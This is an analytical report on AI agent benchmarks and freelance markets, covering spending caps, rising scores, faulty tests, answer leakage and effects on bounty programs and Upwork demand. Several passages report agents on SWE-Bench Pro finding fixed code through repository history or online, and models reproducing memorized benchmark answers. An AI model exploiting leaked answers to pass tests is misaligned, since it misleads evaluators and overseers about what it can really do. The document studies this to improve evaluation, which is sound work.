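For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed agents to spend up to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The cap in Scale Labs' earlier tests was $30. The median project in the index cost $200 when done by a person. If Fable 5 reached its cap on such a project and succeeded, the client would save $50, minus the cost of any checking. At the same cap, the client would lose money on a project that a person had done for less than $150.

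The center chose these caps so that most projects would finish without reaching them, so average spending is lower. An agent that completes a simple chart may use only a small part of its budget. It is more likely to use the whole budget on a hopeless project, because it keeps revising its work until a second AI approves or the money runs out. The caps seem to cover only the use of the models, although agents could have a powerful graphics processor and up to 24 hours per project.

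The caps set an upper limit on model spending. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 cap on each of the 240 projects, the total would have been $36,000, or about $950 for each of its 38 successes. That is more than the average project price of $633. For Opus 4.8, which had a $50 cap and 20 successes, the limit is $600 per success.

A client who tries Fable 5 on every project breaks even when the average attempt costs 15.8% of the average project price, because 15.8% of attempts succeed. If the projects it completes are worth $633 on average, the client can spend up to about $100 per attempt, including the extra checking. If they are worth only $200, the limit is about $32. The higher limit may be more accurate for Fable 5. The early agents completed mostly cheap projects, but the newer models succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones, and longer projects tend to cost more.

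## Rising scores, leaked answers and faulty tests

In February 2025, the best model solved 26.2% of SWE-Lancer's public coding tasks, and a year later a newer model scored 81.4%. The top automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. Models improved a great deal, but the people running the tests also changed the tasks, the scaffolds and the spending limits. Some models had also seen the answers to a widely used coding benchmark during training.

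### SWE-Lancer's scores

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned its $403,000 on the full $1 million collection, which includes both coding and choice tasks. The Decoder reports that the model earned $208,050 of a possible $500,800 on the public half. The later results below cover only the public coding tasks. Their dollar figures come from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* and *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). The later percentages come from OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). The effort setting controls how long a model reasons.

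| Date | Model | Effort | Result on public coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 26.2% |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | High | $56,375 |
| August 2025 | o4-mini | High | $66,000 |
| August 2025 | o3 | High | $86,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High | $112,000 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex | High | 66.3% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Extra high | 79.9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 | High | 69.7% |
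| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Extra high | 74.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Extra high | 76.0% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Extra high | 81.4% |

OpenAI's announcements do not define the later percentages. These are probably solve rates, because OpenAI's system card reports solve rates separately from earnings, which it gives in dollars. If the solved tasks paid the average price, a solve rate of 81.4% would earn about $154,000 of the $189,300 now on offer for public coding tasks.

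Results from before and after the July 2025 revision are hard to compare because the revision changed how the tests run and cut the public total by $47,000. If the whole cut came from coding tasks and OpenAI used the revised set in August, o4-mini's earned share rose from 24% to 35% between April and August. The revision may not explain all of that increase, because the April run used a pre-release version of o4-mini and OpenAI warns that results can vary significantly between runs.

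But the revision can't explain most of the progress since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 26.2%. A footnote to the GPT-5.2 results gives 237 public coding tasks, apparently the original number, so Claude would have solved 62. The current set has 198. Even if Claude had failed all 39 missing tasks, its score on the rest would have been 31%. A score of 81.4% on the current set is about 161 tasks, so faulty tests would have had to reject roughly 100 of Claude's correct solutions to explain the rest of the increase.

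OpenAI left out 40 of the 237 tasks because they did not run on its systems, according to the same footnote. GPT-5.2's solve rate over all 237 would be 62% if it had failed every omitted task and 79% if it had solved them all. OpenAI kept 197 tasks and the current set has 198, so the omitted tasks may be mostly those that the revision removed. Developers often leave tasks out. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group Epoch AI runs that benchmark, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489.

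The scores didn't rise steadily. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for coding, scored five points higher in November than the general-purpose GPT-5.2 did in December. With about 200 tasks, a solve rate near 80% has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could account for part of that difference.

### The Remote Labor Index's scores

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose slowly at first from 2.5% in autumn 2025. A newer version of Manus reached 2.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2%. The Center for AI Safety then published results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

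The Center for AI Safety's current score for Fable 5 is 15.8%. Two earlier articles, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Inbenta's *AI Agents Now Automate 1 in 6 Freelance Jobs* (2026), which appeared on 9 July, report 16.1%. The earlier calculation may have left out four projects, since 38 successes out of 236 gives 16.1% and no whole number of successes out of 240 does.

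The automation rate doesn't rise when work improves but still fails. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. The Center for AI Safety considers Fable 5's ring much better than those of earlier models, but still unprofessional because the prongs that hold the stone are crude. If many deliverables are now this close to passing, a small improvement in the models could raise the automation rate a lot.

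### Better models or better working conditions

The 2026 agents worked under much better conditions than the first ones. The Center for AI Safety gave them a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Kdenlive for video. It ran each model in its developer's coding scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, and added a tool for operating graphical programs. It also added the critic agent and raised the spending caps. The center has not published a comparison of scores with and without the critic, and it has left a careful study of spending for later.

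Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20, although both ran in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5's spending cap was three times as high, but mainly to offset its higher price per token, so most of this gap probably comes from the model. The doubling in score from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is harder to interpret because the model, scaffold and critic all changed together.

The best measurements of what a scaffold contributes come from SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* ran the same models in Codex and in Terminus-2, a plain scaffold with only a command line. The last column shows the scores OpenAI reported.

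| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The smallest model, nano, gained almost 15 points from Codex. It trailed the full model by 13 points in the plain scaffold but by less than 3 in Codex. For the older GPT-5, the difference between scaffolds was 25 points. On SWE-Lancer's public coding tasks, a gain of 15 points would be worth about $28,000 at average prices, which is most of the $34,000 that GPT-4.1 earned in total. A specialised scaffold doesn't always help, though. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported.

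The gains in OpenAI's SWE-Lancer results also have several causes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 13.6 points higher than GPT-5.1-Codex, but it also reasoned for longer and used compaction, which trims the record of a model's earlier work so that it can continue past its usual memory limit. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 5.4 points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex, and this comparison is fairer because OpenAI lists both models at the extra-high reasoning setting.

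### How public projects leak answers

When a test is built from a finished repair, its answer already exists. In an open-source project, anyone can read the original issue, the discussion, the code fix and the release notes. This material can reach a model in three ways.

Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, is the most difficult problem to prevent. AI companies train on large amounts of public code, which may include the repair that a task asks for. Even if the model can't reproduce that repair exactly, it can infer the missing feature if it was trained on information about how a later version of the program works. Researchers can't remove the effects of this training during the test.

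An agent with internet access can also find the current version of the project online, where the bug is already fixed. The test environment itself may contain the fix too. When researchers restore the project to its state before the fix, later changes can remain in the repository's history unless the researchers delete them.

The Center for AI Safety saw agents use both of these routes on SWE-Bench Pro. It replaced the history with a single starting version and blocked access to GitHub, but warns that more powerful models may find other ways around the test.

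Leaked answers make a score less useful for predicting future work. A model that remembers how Expensify fixed the vanishing expenses will pass that task and earn the $250, but the memory won't help it fix a new bug.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining tasks had faulty tests, and models had trained on some of the answers. The best score had only risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow rise.

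OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the tasks to be seriously flawed. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the code, so they failed many correct repairs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

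One task came from a pull request that fixed three problems in a function for modular arithmetic. The description given to the model covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If none of these could be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, so the best score of 80.9% was already close to the limit. The audit would also have missed most tasks with tests that are too easy, since o3 would have passed those consistently.

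GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of Django, the web software being repaired. The 31 tasks account for about six percentage points of GPT-5.2's 80% score, although it may have solved some by guessing well.

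OpenAI then looked for contamination in models from three companies. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, with GPT-5 varying its approach. Another model rated how much the three models revealed, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had revealed the answer in its questions. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini, given only a task's identification number, produced the repair with the correct line numbers.

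This is strong evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks, but weaker evidence of how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks affected for each model. A model can also memorize a task that it could have solved anyway.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. OpenAI's first contamination check found fewer and milder cases in that benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. But within eight months the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro too.

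In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then ran the tests and read the surrounding code for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it.

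The faults fell into four groups:

- Tests that insist on details of the code that the instructions do not specify.
- Instructions that leave out something the tests require.
- Tests that check too little, so that incomplete repairs pass.
- Instructions that point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

Only the third group makes tasks too easy. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, which leaves about 25% where a correct solution could fail. If models failed all of those, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so models must be passing some of the tasks that the engineers considered unfair. They may be guessing the missing requirements from the project's other code or remembering the fix.

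Benchmark makers can avoid the strictest tests by checking only what the program does, as SWE-Lancer's browser tests and Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark do. This approach does not address leaked answers.

### What this means for SWE-Lancer

OpenAI's two published audits don't cover SWE-Lancer, so their percentages don't necessarily apply to it. Its answers could still leak, because Expensify's code, issues and accepted repairs are public, and the threads for the choice tasks show which proposal the company picked. Since the revision, researchers can run the tests offline, which prevents models from looking up the answers online. They still have to remove later changes from the project's history, and they can't remove any answers a model learned in training.

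Because SWE-Lancer uses browser tests, overly strict tests are probably rarer than in SWE-bench Verified, but tests that check too little may be more common. The three independent reviews of each set of tests are some reassurance, but three experts had also reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified. People have already found faults in SWE-Lancer, including those that led to the revision and those in the three coding tasks that Inspect Evals excludes.

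A fault can also affect the dollar total more than the solve rate. If the revision's $47,000 cut came entirely from the 39 missing coding tasks, those tasks averaged about $1,200 each, compared with $956 for the remaining tasks.

OpenAI could look for one kind of leak by comparing results on the public and private halves of SWE-Lancer. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned about 42% of the money in the public half and 39% in the private half. If a newer model did much better on the public half, it might have trained on the published tests. But a small gap would not rule out contamination, because Expensify's repairs for both halves are public and a model could have learned both sets of answers equally well.

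### Private tests and fresh tasks

Keeping a benchmark private works best when the answers are private too. Revelo kept its 20 freelance jobs unpublished until it tested models on them. Most of the Remote Labor Index is also private, and freelancers originally made most of its projects for individual clients. Both sets of tasks are less likely to be in training data than Expensify's repairs. But testing a commercial model can weaken that privacy, because it usually means sending the task to the developer's computers.

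OpenAI favours tasks that experts write in private for a benchmark. This avoids both public answers and tests that a project's developers wrote for another purpose. But nobody has paid anyone to do a newly written task, so its dollar value has to be estimated, as in GDPval.

Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Outsiders could question SWE-Lancer's missing screenshots and exclude its broken tasks because half of the benchmark is public. For the private half, they have to trust OpenAI, which also sells some of the models it tests. A few public examples don't solve this problem. If an outsider checked all ten public projects in the Remote Labor Index and found no faults, up to 26% of all the projects could still be faulty at the 95% confidence level, even if those ten were a random sample. An independent auditor with access to the private tasks could check far more, and the benchmark's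 owner could publish tasks after retiring them.

Researchers could also limit contamination by using new tasks. Expensify keeps posting bounties, so they could test a model on bugs that the company fixed after the model's training data ended. The model can't have memorised those repairs, although it could still find them online or in the project's history. The tasks would not have to stay secret, so outsiders could inspect the whole benchmark.

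However, a new batch of tasks may be easier or harder than the last. An older model can help to measure the difference. If a model whose training ended before either batch of repairs existed solves 40% of both, the batches are probably about equally hard for AI. Suppose a newer model, trained after the first batch of repairs but before the second, solves 80% of the first batch and 65% of the second. The 15-point drop suggests that leaked answers raised its first score.

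Each batch also needs new tests, and about 100 engineers wrote the ones for SWE-Lancer. The tasks remain unseen only until the next model trains on the published repairs. Small batches also give imprecise results. On 50 tasks, a solve rate of 65% has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so researchers would need several batches to detect a 15-point drop with confidence.

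## What happens when AI enters bounty and freelance markets

Current models solve most of SWE-Lancer's public coding tasks, but most of the few published attempts to have AI agents pursue real jobs have earned almost nothing. SWE-Lancer's coding tasks only require a working fix, while a freelancer also has to find the job, win it, prove their identity, satisfy a reviewer before a competitor does and then wait to be paid.

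### From a working fix to a payment

In *The Expensify Bot Trap*, Roumy describes spending three days on bug fixes for Expensify's $250 bounties. A bot closed all five pull requests within hours, some within minutes, because Expensify had not assigned Roumy to the issues. If the fixes worked, as Roumy believes, they would have counted for $1,250 on a benchmark. Expensify paid nothing, and no human reviewer looked at the code. This is one person's account, but it fits Expensify's practice of choosing a developer before anyone writes code.

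Where projects don't assign the work in advance, speed matters more. On Algora, clients pay when they merge a solution. Clawdbytes' *I tried to make Claude make me money on open source bounties* (2026) summarises a developer's search for work there in May 2026. Each legitimate bounty between $50 and $1,000 drew 8 to 158 attempts within hours. One $170 bounty had 158 comments announcing an attempt and at least ten pull requests. If ten pull requests have an equal chance of being merged, each is worth $17 on average, before the cost of running the agent.

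Benchmarks don't account for competition between agents for the same payment. If ten agents solved that $170 task in a benchmark, their makers could report $1,700 in earnings between them, but a real client would pay only once. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which agents' pull requests most often went unmerged because they failed tests or because another pull request had already resolved the issue.

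Reputation also affects whether a pull request is accepted. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, in which an author's earlier dealings with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. An agent with a new account has no such history or ties. The same review cites a study of abandoned pull requests, in which contributors most often blamed a lack of response from the people who were supposed to reply.

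### Trials with real money

The developer behind the Algora search wanted to repeat a success that had spread on social media. According to ztc00, in *Testing Claude's ability to earn money on open-source bounties*, an agent had worked unsupervised for 22 hours, found a bounty, submitted a pull request and collected $16.88. It used 22 million tokens, so it made a profit only if the tokens cost less than about 77 cents per million. ztc00 suspected that the money came from a private security platform rather than a public bounty board.

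ztc00 had a $20 budget for Claude and got no pull requests accepted. Many of the bounties were crowded with competitors, and some paid only $1, less than the tokens would cost. Others had been claimed by people who then became inactive. ztc00 wrote a program to find abandoned bounties, but three scans over two days found none ready to take over. The trial is therefore better evidence about the market than about Claude's programming.

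Other people have tried job boards built for AI agents. Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced* follows an operator called Andy who signed his agent up to seven boards on 1 September 2026. On TaskMarket, it completed and won 192 tasks, but by morning Andy had no money he could spend. Another board released his pay to a digital wallet he couldn't collect it from. A third lets an agent win a bounty but requires a human to claim the money. Upwork avoids that problem by paying only humans, so an agent there needs a person behind it.

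| Trial | Attempts | Accepted | Earnings | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that ztc00 tried to copy | 22 hours of work | 1 bounty | $16.88 | 22 million tokens |
| ztc00's search with Claude | 60 or 80 issues examined | 0 | $0 | $20 budget |
| Andy's agent on TaskMarket | 192 tasks | 192 | $0 available to spend | – |
| Agent on the dealwork board | 7 contracts | 7 | $14.99, less $12.60 in disputes | – |
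| Aurora | 25 bids | 0 | $0 | – |

The last row comes from *25 Bids, 0 Acceptances*, a blog post written in the name of Aurora, an AI agent that spent 48 hours bidding on boards without identity checks. The agent on dealwork kept $2.39 after the disputes. Even the number of issues ztc00 searched is uncertain, because the title gives 60 and Clawdbytes gives 80.

One developer estimates that an agent earned $500 to $800 in a month, partly in digital tokens. Trials like this are small and self-reported, and people may be more likely to publish dramatic results. Nobody seems to have published a large trial with a fixed list of jobs, independent records of which work was accepted, and a full account of the costs.

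Low earnings don't show that the agents write bad code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that maintainers merge 84.3% of pull requests by Claude and 73.5% of those by OpenAI's Codex. These pull requests were not attempts to win bounties, and many probably came from developers already working on the projects. Those developers can choose suitable tasks, explain the changes and answer reviewers, which leaves the agent mainly with the part of the work that SWE-Lancer tests.

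### Why some projects stopped paying

Tuist, which makes tools for app developers, ended its code bounties in July 2025. The company explains in *Discountinuing the bounty program* that many pull requests had taken longer to review than its staff would have needed to write the code. It accepted the extra time when a contributor wanted to learn, but few did. Then people began submitting code from AI agents, and much of it didn't even compile, which they could have discovered by building the program once on their own computers.

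The software project Archestra kept offering bounties, but they attracted so many low-quality comments and pull requests that one employee spent half a day every week removing them. One issue grew to 253 comments, many of them useless plans posted by bots, which made it hard to find messages from people doing the work. Another issue, a request to support one more AI provider, received 27 pull requests, most of them untested.

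When code is cheap to produce, bounties give people a reason to submit work that will almost certainly fail. Suppose an agent can write a pull request for 50 cents and the bounty is $250. The agent's owner breaks even if one submission in 500 wins, but the project has to deal with the other 499.

The best-known bounty program to close paid for reports of security flaws in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool maintained by Daniel Stenberg. It began in 2019 and had paid over $90,000 for 81 real flaws, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025). By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine. Three or four people worked on each report, usually for about half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours, so they spent at least 30 hours in total for every real flaw.

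Stenberg could clearly attribute only about 20% of the reports to AI, though he suspected it in others. He closed the bounty in early 2026. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* reports that after a month curl began accepting reports again, through the security platform HackerOne, but without paying for them. Neowin's *Turso retires bug bounty program* describes how the database company Turso also ended its $1,000 reward for serious bugs after a flood of AI submissions.

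Curl's experience applies only partly to code bounties. In both cases, a reward attracts submissions that are easy to produce but that a few experts have to check. But a false security report can sound convincing, and someone has to work out why the supposed attack fails, whereas a project can automatically reject code that doesn't compile. Expensify can also limit each job to one developer, while curl can't assign people to flaws that nobody has found yet.

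AI can overload a project's reviewers even when prize money isn't the cause. Godot, an open-source game engine, announced a stricter contribution policy in 2026 because its maintainers could not keep up with new pull requests. AI had made them easier to write, while the number of qualified reviewers stayed the same. Godot did not mention bounties among its reasons. The policy bans autonomous agents and substantial AI-generated code, so Godot could reject an agent's repair even if it were perfect. People with three or fewer merged pull requests also need permission before they add a feature or reorganise much of the code.

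Projects on GitHub can also limit pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off, using new settings described in GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026).

### Whether better models have helped maintainers

Security reports have probably improved the most. Axios reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code in its first tests, and that an agent from the company Aisle found three in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. By April 2026, even Stenberg reportedly thought the wave of false reports was ending. But a popular project that once received two or three reports a week may now get hundreds at once, and real flaws also take time to confirm and fix.

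Better code helps less with a bounty that has only one winner. If all 27 pull requests for Archestra's issue had been excellent, the project would still have needed only one, and it might have spent longer choosing because bad code is quick to reject.

Godot's maintainers have another objection, which would remain even if AI wrote better code. They volunteer their time partly to train newcomers who may later become reviewers, and they see little point in giving detailed feedback to a machine. They also want a human to take responsibility for each change and fix it if it breaks. Godot plans to review the policy as AI tools change.

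### The OpenAI and Upwork study

Clients on a large marketplace can also use AI themselves instead of hiring anyone. OpenAI and Upwork looked for signs of this in a joint study, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI announced on 10 November 2026 in *Work at the Frontier*. The researchers used an AI model to sort 36,896 ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026 into Upwork's categories of work. They then compared the results with each category's share of Upwork job posts.

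Researchers compared how common 63 categories of work were in ChatGPT in late 2025 with their shares of Upwork posts in early 2023, then checked how those Upwork shares had changed by late 2025. In 43 categories, the change was consistent with simple replacement by AI: work that was relatively common in ChatGPT lost share on Upwork, or work that was relatively rare in ChatGPT gained it. Roughly half the categories would fit this pattern by chance. Content writing is the clearest example, with posts falling more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall.

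Both calculations divide by a category's share in early 2023. If that share happened to be unusually low, the category would later seem both heavily used in ChatGPT and fast-growing on Upwork. This error would work against the pattern that Chin and colleagues found, so it can't explain the pattern.

Programming shows no single trend. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, these categories changed their share of all Upwork posts:

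| Category | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mobile development | +2.27 |
| Software testing | +0.58 |
| Scripts and utilities | −0.35 |
| Web and mobile design | −0.68 |
| Web development | −1.98 |

The changes almost cancel out, so clients seem to have moved between kinds of software work more than they abandoned it. But these are shares of posts, and the study doesn't report the total. If the total fell by a fifth, a category could keep its share and still lose a fifth of its jobs.

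The ChatGPT figures are also a poor measure of AI use in programming, because they come from conversations on consumer accounts and many developers use separate coding tools such as Codex or Claude Code. Web development made up only 0.46% of the conversations, yet it lost more share on Upwork than any other category. AI could have caused much of that loss through coding tools that the ChatGPT data doesn't cover.

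Chin and colleagues then compared AI-related jobs with other jobs in the same category and month. They counted a job as AI-related if the client wanted AI skills, required AI tools or asked someone to improve AI output. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for these jobs, but hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher. Among hourly jobs that led to a hire, freelancers worked about 41% more hours on AI-related ones in the first 90 days. If fixed-price jobs follow the same pattern, the extra hours and slightly higher rate would raise budgets by 43%, so most of the difference would come from clients buying more work rather than paying more per hour.

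AI-related posts also more often combined tasks that had rarely appeared together before generative AI. These pairs made up about 8.4% of the task pairs in an average AI-related post, compared with 2.4% in other posts. For example, a client might want someone to build a chatbot and connect it to an existing app. A benchmark made of single bug fixes leaves out such combinations.

The budgets are what clients posted, not what they paid. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because clients who ask for AI may be larger companies with bigger projects. The budgets also don't show whether the price of an ordinary repair has fallen.

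Three of the study's six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork. OpenAI sells AI, and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers, so both benefit from the message that AI creates larger projects for people. Upwork is also an OpenAI customer, according to an OpenAI article about Upwork's AI system, Uma. Still, the study reports the decline in writing and describes its results as correlations, which makes it more useful than a promotional survey.

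### Other evidence on demand and pay

The loss was clearer in an earlier study of 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports that after ChatGPT appeared, posts for work that seemed easy to automate fell by 21% relative to posts for manual work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that the automatable group included coding as well as writing. This review also cites a study in which demand rose for skilled workers in fields such as machine-learning programming but fell for novices. The 21% figure predates today's coding agents, so the effect on programming could be much larger now.

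SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. In the categories most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7%. Profiles, education, work history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while the hourly rate became more useful. Demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. This makes sense if AI lets a less experienced programmer produce code that a client can't distinguish from an expert's.

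Commercial counts show larger declines but differ on which jobs are disappearing. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a count by the data company Vollna in which Upwork posts for IT and networking fell by 27%. It also reports that entry-level posts fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. SWE-Lancer's $250 repairs and the median project in the Remote Labor Index fall within that range.

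GigRadar (2026), which sells services to Upwork freelancers, reports the opposite pattern for the second quarter of 2026. Expert-level jobs fell by 19.1% and entry-level jobs by 10.9%. Jobs above $5,000 fell the most and those below $100 the least. The two sets of figures cover different periods, and both come from companies with something to sell or from second-hand reports, so neither settles the question. Benchmarks mostly contain work that ends in a file, so GigRadar's most relevant finding is that jobs delivered as a single file fell by 19.9%, while jobs that need a live human fell by only 1.6%.

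### Why AI lowers the price of work it can do

A developer who could earn $15 an hour elsewhere won't do a ten-hour repair for less than $150. If AI cuts the work to two hours, that minimum falls to $30 plus the cost of the AI. Other developers have the same tools, so competition pushes the price down towards that level even if the client never uses AI.

The client may also use an agent directly instead of hiring a developer. If an agent can reliably write the patch for $5 and the extra checking costs $30, the client has little reason to pay anyone more than $35. A company with the only capable model could charge almost as much as a human does, but several companies sell models that can repair code.

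A benchmark total overstates what a model would later earn, because the price of a task falls once the model can do it. If a model can do 100 repairs that used to cost $250 each, its benchmark total is $25,000. If the price then falls to $35, clients would spend only $3,500 on the same repairs and save the other $21,500. The tasks that contribute to a model's score are therefore the ones whose old prices are least likely to last.

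Lower prices could also create more work. A company that ignored small faults at $250 each might fix hundreds at $35, but it would need about 714 repairs to spend the original $25,000. Huxiu reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production on Upwork grew by 90% in early 2026 while average revenue per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total revenue grew by about 65%. But many of those contracts were probably for new kinds of work, so the figures don't show how the price of an identical job changed.

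The price of an ordinary repair may collapse without a fall in posted prices. GigRadar found fewer cheap jobs on Upwork, but those jobs paid no less than before. Suppose clients used to post 100 repairs at $250 each and now have AI do half of them for $35 each. They still post the other 50 at $250, so the average posted price doesn't reflect the repairs done by AI, which now cost 86% less and no longer appear on the marketplace.

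## What self-contained paid tasks leave out of software work

If an AI agent did every repair that Expensify posts, the company would still have a great deal of software work left. Someone would have to decide which repairs are worth making, fit them together and deal with later problems. Bounties suit only the part of developers' work that can be requested in writing, done more or less alone and soon accepted or rejected.

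### Work that rarely becomes a bounty

Much of a developer's job happens before anyone can describe the task. A customer who complains that the totals are wrong may have found a bug or misread a setting, or may want a new feature, and someone has to find out which. A freelancer who took on the issue about vanishing expenses skipped this stage, because the issue already specified the missing message.

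Sometimes the best response to a feature request is to build nothing. Suppose a client asks for a new export button, and a developer points out that the existing one already produces the right file. The team saves two weeks of work, but the developer would earn nothing from a bounty paid on merging, because there is no pull request to merge.

Employees also learn things that nobody has written down, such as why one large customer's invoices skip a step. Companies tend not to offer strangers work that depends on this knowledge, as naterush noticed in Expensify's issue threads. Other work depends on colleagues, as the server side of the fix for vanishing expenses did.

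Reviewing is a partial exception, because Expensify and Actual Budget pay for it. But SWE-Lancer's choice tasks only involve choosing between written plans, which is a small part of a reviewer's work.

Keeping systems running is even harder to sell as a self-contained task. When a server fails at night, someone has to work out whether to restart it, undo the latest release or call a supplier. Customers can't wait while freelancers send in proposals.

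Self-contained paid tasks also leave out later maintenance, which is when careless code causes the most trouble. A freelancer's responsibility for an Expensify repair largely ends after the seven-day wait for regressions, but an employee may have to change the same code two years later, when a tax rule is different and nobody remembers why the code works as it does.

### How much of the job is writing code

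The blogger Dubach estimates that writing code makes up 25–35% of the software development lifecycle. The figure is rough, and the share presumably differs a lot between a start-up and a bank, but it gives an idea of the limit on how far faster coding can raise output. A developer might spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code. If AI did all of that instantly, the same work would take 28 hours, so the developer could finish at most 43% more in a week.

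Faster coding can also create more work other than coding. Dubach reports that teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91%. If the same developer used to review code for five hours a week, a 91% increase would take up about four and a half of the 12 hours saved. In an October 2026 update, Dubach adds that DORA, a research programme on software delivery, has linked AI use to higher output and less stable software.

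A SWE-Lancer coding task covers slightly more than writing code, because the agent also has to trace the fault.

### One prompt, tidy files and no company

Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, examined three benchmarks of valuable work outside coding: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

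GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents all give the agent a single fixed prompt and grade what it returns. People doing the same work would normally ask questions, show drafts and get corrections. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the files the job needs, whereas an office worker first has to find them among many others. APEX-Agents adds duplicates and half-finished projects, though Brand and Burnham can't say how realistic this is. None of the three gives the agent the company policies, processes and strategy that might change the right answer.

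Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI systems with high scores to change jobs before replacing them. Suppose an analyst spends six hours a day writing reports and two hours deciding what to write and checking the results. If AI writes the reports, the analyst can request many more and spend most of the day deciding what to request and checking the results. The job still exists, although the employer may need fewer analysts. Brand and Burnham say programmers had already seen a similar change in the months before the review.

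The review compares the three non-coding benchmarks it assesses with SWE-bench Verified, which also covers a narrow part of a profession. Two of the review's criticisms apply directly to SWE-Lancer's coding tasks. The agent gets one description and can't ask Expensify to clarify it, and it has no information about the company's plans or customers.

The criticism about tidy inputs applies less well here, because a SWE-Lancer agent receives a large working app and has to find the relevant files itself. An agent can also learn a project's naming habits from the existing files and its expected behaviour from the existing tests. It may therefore need less outside information than an agent that writes a sales report, at least in companies that keep their code well organised.

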